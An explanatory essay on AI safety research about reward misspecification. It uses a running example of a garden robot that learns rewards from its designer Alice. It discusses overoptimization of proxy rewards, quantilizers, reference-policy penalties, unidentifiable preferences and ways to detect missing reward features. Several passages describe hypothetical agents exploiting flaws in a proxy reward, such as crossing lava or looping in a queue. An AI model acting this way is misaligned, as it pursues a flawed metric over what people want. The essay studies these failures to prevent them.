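If V is 0.5 and v is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, and Gao and colleagues used 100,000 comparisons in their study of overoptimization. But 2.3 billion bits is only about 290 megabytes, which might be possible to convey in other ways. Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they suppose that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations,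 not measurements, so the theorem does not establish that any particular system is dangerous.

It also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. An extension allows similar outcomes to share a reward, but the rewards of different groups remain independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that the extension would not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That conclusion seems hasty, because if the agent could always shut itself down, and all the resulting outcomes were equally good, p would be 1 and the theorem would require only D bits.

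Within these assumptions, a fully informed agent is dangerous because it finds and pursues the outcomes where the proxy is badly wrong. An agent that knows little about its environment can't find them. The result also applies to a robot that has stopped learning and plans with the average reward of its posterior, since that average is a fixed proxy too. It doesn't apply to an agent that keeps learning what people want as it works, which Marklund and colleagues suggest as one remedy.

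Their other remedy is to limit the agent's capabilities. They proved that, however little information the designer conveys, some proxy and some degree of optimization lead to better results than the harmless baseline. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, holds if the agent stays close to a random choice among the best uninformed policies and some of those policies are sometimes better than others. The proof shows that a suitable amount of optimization exists but doesn't specify the amount.

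### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed an earlier form of this restraint, the quantilizer. As *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines it, a quantilizer ranks the options by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. Suppose q is 10% and the base distribution is the old robot's trips. The top tenth by proxy score then contains the 1% of trips that cross lava, and short detours make up the other 9%. The quantilizer therefore crosses lava on 10% of its trips, and its average true score is −6.5, better than the old robot's −8.03 and the full optimizer's −11.

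No option can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If q is 10%, a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance per decision under the base distribution has at most a one-in-100,000 chance, however bad it is and however much the proxy favours it. This guarantee requires no estimate of r. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is probably safe even if nobody inspects the apple taken. The protection weakens over long tasks if the agent makes a new draw at each step. With q at 10%, a particular sequence of ten actions could become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

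### The price of staying close

All of these methods need a good reference policy, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. The reference policy also has to work in the environment where the new agent will act. Alice can use her old robot's behavior as the reference only because that robot already handles a garden with lava. If it crossed the lava on half its trips, staying close to its behavior would offer little protection.

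Estimating r is also hard. Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and calculating a confidence interval for the correlation. But a sample of 50 trips by the old robot has about a 60% chance of containing no lava. If it contains none, Alice's two rewards would agree on every trip, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1, and the penalty would disappear, so the new robot would cross the lava. The penalty is most needed for rare disasters, which a sample is also most likely to miss.

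Even with the right r, limiting distance from the reference policy prevents large improvements as well as large failures. Visiting a state that the reference policy never visits makes χ² infinite, so the robot avoids a pot of gold there just as it would avoid lava. Laidlaw and colleagues also constructed environments where a different policy would improve both the proxy and the true reward, but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. In their experiments, the chi-squared penalty on states and actions kept about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation.

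## What if the true reward is not among the hypotheses?

Staying close to a reference policy requires no list of possible rewards, but it blocks large improvements. An agent that plans with a posterior can improve more, as long as its list contains a reward close to the true one. In the lava example, the list included R2, the reward Alice wanted. Suppose instead that nobody had thought of a penalty for lava, so the robot considers only R1 and R3.

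After reading Alice's reward at β = 1, the robot gives R1 a probability of 0.881 and R3 a probability of 0.119. Neither reward penalizes lava, so the lava path scores −1 and the detour −6 under both. The average planner, the worst-case planner and a robot that maximizes CVaR all cross the lava, because caution protects a robot only against possibilities it represents, and here none of them makes lava bad. The robot also has no reason to ask Alice about lava, since no answer it considers possible would change its plan.

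Adding R2 to the list would fix this example, but sometimes no reward of the assumed form is close to the truth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named linear rewards as a key limitation of their work for this reason, and gave the example of a robot that receives terrain as colour values. In their pictures of Lavaland, the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. A screen makes yellow by mixing red and green light, so under a linear reward the target is worth the red weight plus the green weight, grass is worth the green weight alone, and lava is worth the red weight alone. If the target is worth +1 and grass −0.2, the red weight has to be 1.2, which makes lava worth more than the target. Even if the robot considered every possible pair of weights, none would fit what Alice wants from all three.

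Like the list of rewards, the observation model can be wrong. For instance, *Inverse reward design* assumes that a designer's mistakes are independent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls it behavioural misspecification when a person doesn't decide the way the model assumes. The calculation still produces a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's.

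### Separating goals from mistakes

This would matter less if a robot could learn how people decide from the same behaviour that shows what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to learn both. They describe a person as a reward paired with a planner. The planner is any rule that turns a reward into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows the person's entire policy can rule out only the pairs that would produce a different policy.

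Observing a person's policy alone excludes no rewards, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to conclude that, whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest possible regret.

A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description. Here are four pairs that all explain why Alice takes the dirt path in the training garden:

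| Planner | Reward | Implied picture of Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the total | −1 for dirt, −3 for grass | She wants short trips and dislikes grass |
| Minimize the total | +1 for dirt, +3 for grass | She likes grass and always acts against her own wishes |
| Take the dirt path regardless | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing |
| Take the action with the most immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is exactly what she wants |

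The minimizing pair is the sensible one with the signs reversed, so its program is about as long. A robot that accepted it and tried to help Alice would drive over the grass. The last two pairs take only a few lines of code to build from a record of her behaviour. No pair can be much simpler than that record, because running a pair's planner on its reward reproduces the record. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the simplest available.

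This ambiguity doesn't shrink with more environments, unlike the ambiguity that remains when the model of the person is correct. In every garden, someone who minimizes the reversed reward behaves the same way as someone who maximizes the original one.

A weakness of the argument is that Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They also have to assume a "reasonable" programming language, because program length depends on the language. They support the conjecture by pointing to how much detail a full account of human bias would need. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

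The usual reply is that modest assumptions about people are enough in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann are open to this. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. A program given a few of these assumptions might be able to infer the rest.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves a result that gives this reply some support. Suppose a person takes every action at least occasionally but takes the best ones most often. A robot that assumes the action-based model with the rationality parameter β will infer a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, even if the person's mistakes don't follow that model's formula. If Alice took the dirt path on 60% of trips instead of 88%, the robot would infer a difference of 0.4 points between the paths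 instead of 2, but it would still choose the dirt path.

The assumption rules out the Alice who always acts against her wishes. It also rules out ordinary people whose most frequent choice is a mistake, such as a driver who always takes the familiar road because she has forgotten the faster one. The guarantee applies only to the environment where the robot observed the person.

### Options the person never considered

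The forgotten road is an example of what Freedman, Shah and Dragan call choice-set misspecification in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). To learn from a choice, a robot has to know what the person was choosing from. Their example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she didn't notice a cheaper one with dull packaging. A robot that thinks she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

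Such an error can reverse the conclusion. Suppose Alice knows two routes, one over four dirt squares and one over six, and takes the shorter. The robot is estimating whether dirt is worth −1 or +1 to her, and starts with even odds. With β = 1, if the robot considers the two routes Alice knows, it gives −1 a probability of 88%. If it instead leaves out the six-square route and wrongly assumes she knows a two-square shortcut, she appears to have chosen the longer route, and the robot gives +1 a probability of 88%.

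Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of error in four simulated grids with lava and a goal, using 24 cases of each kind. They measured regret against a robot that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means the wrong assumption happened to help.

| Who has the best demonstration among their options? | Robot's assumed options, compared with the person's | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
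| Both | Fewer | 0.04 |
| Both | More | −0.04 |
| Both | Partly different | −0.001 |
| Only the robot's assumed set | More | 0.228 |
| Only the robot's assumed set | Partly different | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so most mistakes about the options did no damage. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. With this kind of error, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set, as in the dirt example, and the robot then learns the opposite of what the person wants.

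In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues simulated a more realistic bias. The person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people can take "goal" to mean "end". One path avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal, so she demonstrated a long route that crossed some lava. The robot assumed that she had considered the lava-free path and rejected it, and its regret was 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes the robot less likely to learn the opposite of the truth, the worst kind of error. But a larger set also makes the robot more likely to treat an oversight as a preference, as in the fifth grid, where it assumed more options than the person considered.

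### How much error the standard models can absorb

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors are harmless for the three most common models of a person, assuming the robot has unlimited data. An error is harmless by their stricter standard if the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly, and by their weaker one if it still has the right optimal policies.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the full ranking | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
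|---|---|---|
| The person is always optimal | None | None |
| Action-based model with β | A wrong β | Any mistakes, if the best actions remain the most frequent |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness | A wider set with no simple description |

None of these models guarantees the right optimal policies if the robot has the wrong discount factor or transition rule. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that a slightly wrong value can lead to a very wrong reward, though Skalse and Abate had earlier expected only a small error. The paper measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies alike, to 1. If the robot's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, and rewards that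 far apart are nearly unrelated.

For instance, suppose the shaping in the kitchen example is a thousand times larger, so the robot loses 9,000 points when it enters the kitchen and gains 10,000 on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9 these still cancel out, so the person's behaviour fits this reward as well as the unshaped one. But if the right discount factor is 0.91, the later gain is worth 9,100 and every visit to the kitchen earns 100 points. A robot that plans with this reward and the corrected discount factor will keep returning to the kitchen.

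This is a worst case, and a prior that makes such enormous rewards unlikely would avoid it. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of rewards could help, but point out that the restricted set still has to contain the true one.

Villin and colleagues reach a more encouraging result for milder errors. They assume some reward near the true one explains the expert's behaviour. The expert's loss then grows with the square of the mismatch, and the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert performs, apart from error due to limited data. A wrong β only rescales the reward, which agrees with Skalse and Abate's result. But with few demonstrations, a β that is too high makes the posterior overconfident.

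Confusing what people value for its own sake with what they value for its consequences can do more damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a three-state example in which the learned reward for each state equals its long-run value plus a constant. The states could be home, a queue and a concert, worth 0, −1 and 10 points per step. Someone at home who tries to join the queue succeeds one time in ten, and after the concert she goes home. The best policy averages 0.75 points per step. The queue's long-run value is 7.5 points above home's because the queue leads to the concert. An agent that treats those 7.5 points as a reward for queueing stays in the queue forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step.

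More realistic models of people would presumably help, but it is hard to tell which models are better. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) compared models of human behaviour in highway driving and in handing over objects. No standard measure of model quality consistently identified the models that produced better robot policies. The evidence is indirect, because the robots used these models as training partners and not to infer rewards. Still, it suggests that closely matching recorded behaviour is not enough reason to trust a model.

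### Noticing that nothing fits

A robot may be able to detect that its list is incomplete even if it can't complete it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this by inferring β along with the reward weights w:

P(w, β | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | w, β) × P(w, β)

If some reward explains the person's behaviour, the posterior favours that reward and a high β. If none does, the behaviour looks random under every reward, so the posterior favours a low β and the probabilities of the rewards stay close to the prior. The robot can then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input. Bobu and colleagues keep the overall size of the reward weights fixed, because multiplying them all by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten.

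In one study, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup to a table. The robot's model included three features: efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the participants kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the right feature. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which was not one of the features, confidence was low for every reward.

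The check failed when the missing feature was correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Bobu and colleagues also found something close to a false alarm. People asked to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, but lowering it at once was better under the robot's formula. A single demonstration therefore looked poorly explained, although all 12 together indicated the right feature.

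For physical corrections, the robot needs an answer while it is moving, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut:

estimated β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on effort. Someone who wants the cup closer to the table pushes straight down, so u is close to u* and β is high. Someone who twists the cup upright may also move it towards the table, but inefficiently, so β is low. The lower β is, the less the robot changes its weights, because a low β suggests that the features it knows don't explain the push.

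In a study with 12 more participants, this method led to significantly lower regret than a fixed β when people corrected a feature the robot didn't know about, and there was no significant difference when the robot did know the feature. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task. The method prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction, but it doesn't teach the robot what the person meant.

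This check would miss Alice's problem in the training garden, because R1 explains her behaviour there as well as R2 does. β therefore stays high until the robot meets lava. If Alice isn't there to correct it, the robot crosses the lava with full confidence. If she steers it onto the detour, the check works well. At β = 1, both R1 and R3 give that choice a probability of only 0.7%, compared with 50% at β = 0, so a single correction raises the odds of β = 0 by a factor of about 75.

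### Adding the missing feature

Once somebody knows that a feature is missing, the robot still has to learn it. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a spoken or written correction specifies the feature, and demonstrations show how much it matters. Alice could say "stay off the lava" and then drive around it once. Saying this is much easier than conveying the idea of lava through steering alone, but she has to notice the problem first. Adding the feature without any new evidence about its weight would only bring back the original uncertainty between R1 and R2.

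Other recent methods look for gaps among features that the robot already has. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses variation across demonstrations to find features that a person has left unspecified, then requests input about them, which worked better than asking at random. Merker and colleagues ask questions with a similar aim and assume that a set of candidate features is available, whether from a designer, a learning program or a language model given a description of the task. These methods can discover that Alice has never expressed a view on lava, but only if lava is among the candidates.

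Some errors in features have little effect, which makes them hard to find by testing. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) reports an experiment on a continuous control task in which three weights were fixed at 1 when their true values were 8, 3 and 8. The data exercised these features least, and the error had almost no effect. Such an error could still matter in another environment, just as a wrong weight on lava has no effect in the training garden but matters where there is lava.

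### Training predictors to disagree

A program can search for the missing possibility instead of waiting for a person to name it. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains several predictors on the same labelled examples and pushes them to disagree about unlabelled examples from a new setting. It then uses a few labels from that setting to choose which predictor to keep. Concept extrapolation, an approach Armstrong later worked on, similarly aims to find different ways of extending a concept that agree on familiar cases, and to get more information before choosing between them.

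This could help an ensemble whose members all leave the lava weight at zero. If Alice also gives them unlabelled pictures of gardens with lava, and training rewards them for disagreeing about those pictures, one member may learn to treat lava as harmless and another as terrible. The second is close to R2, although nobody listed R2 as a hypothesis. A cautious planner would then take the detour, and one label from Alice could show which member is right about lava.

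*Diversify and Disambiguate* reports much better performance than earlier methods when many different predictors fit the training data. Its experiments tested label predictors, not agents that plan with a learned reward. Planning is a harder test of the predictors, because a planner searches for situations they score too highly, including situations absent from the unlabelled examples.

The method also needs examples of the new setting before the robot acts there, so it would not have helped Alice if she had no pictures of lava. With only two predictors, they might disagree about something irrelevant, such as whether the grass is in shadow, while both treat lava as harmless. If the robot's vision software labels lava as grass, every predictor receives the same input for both, so training cannot make them disagree about whether lava differs from grass.
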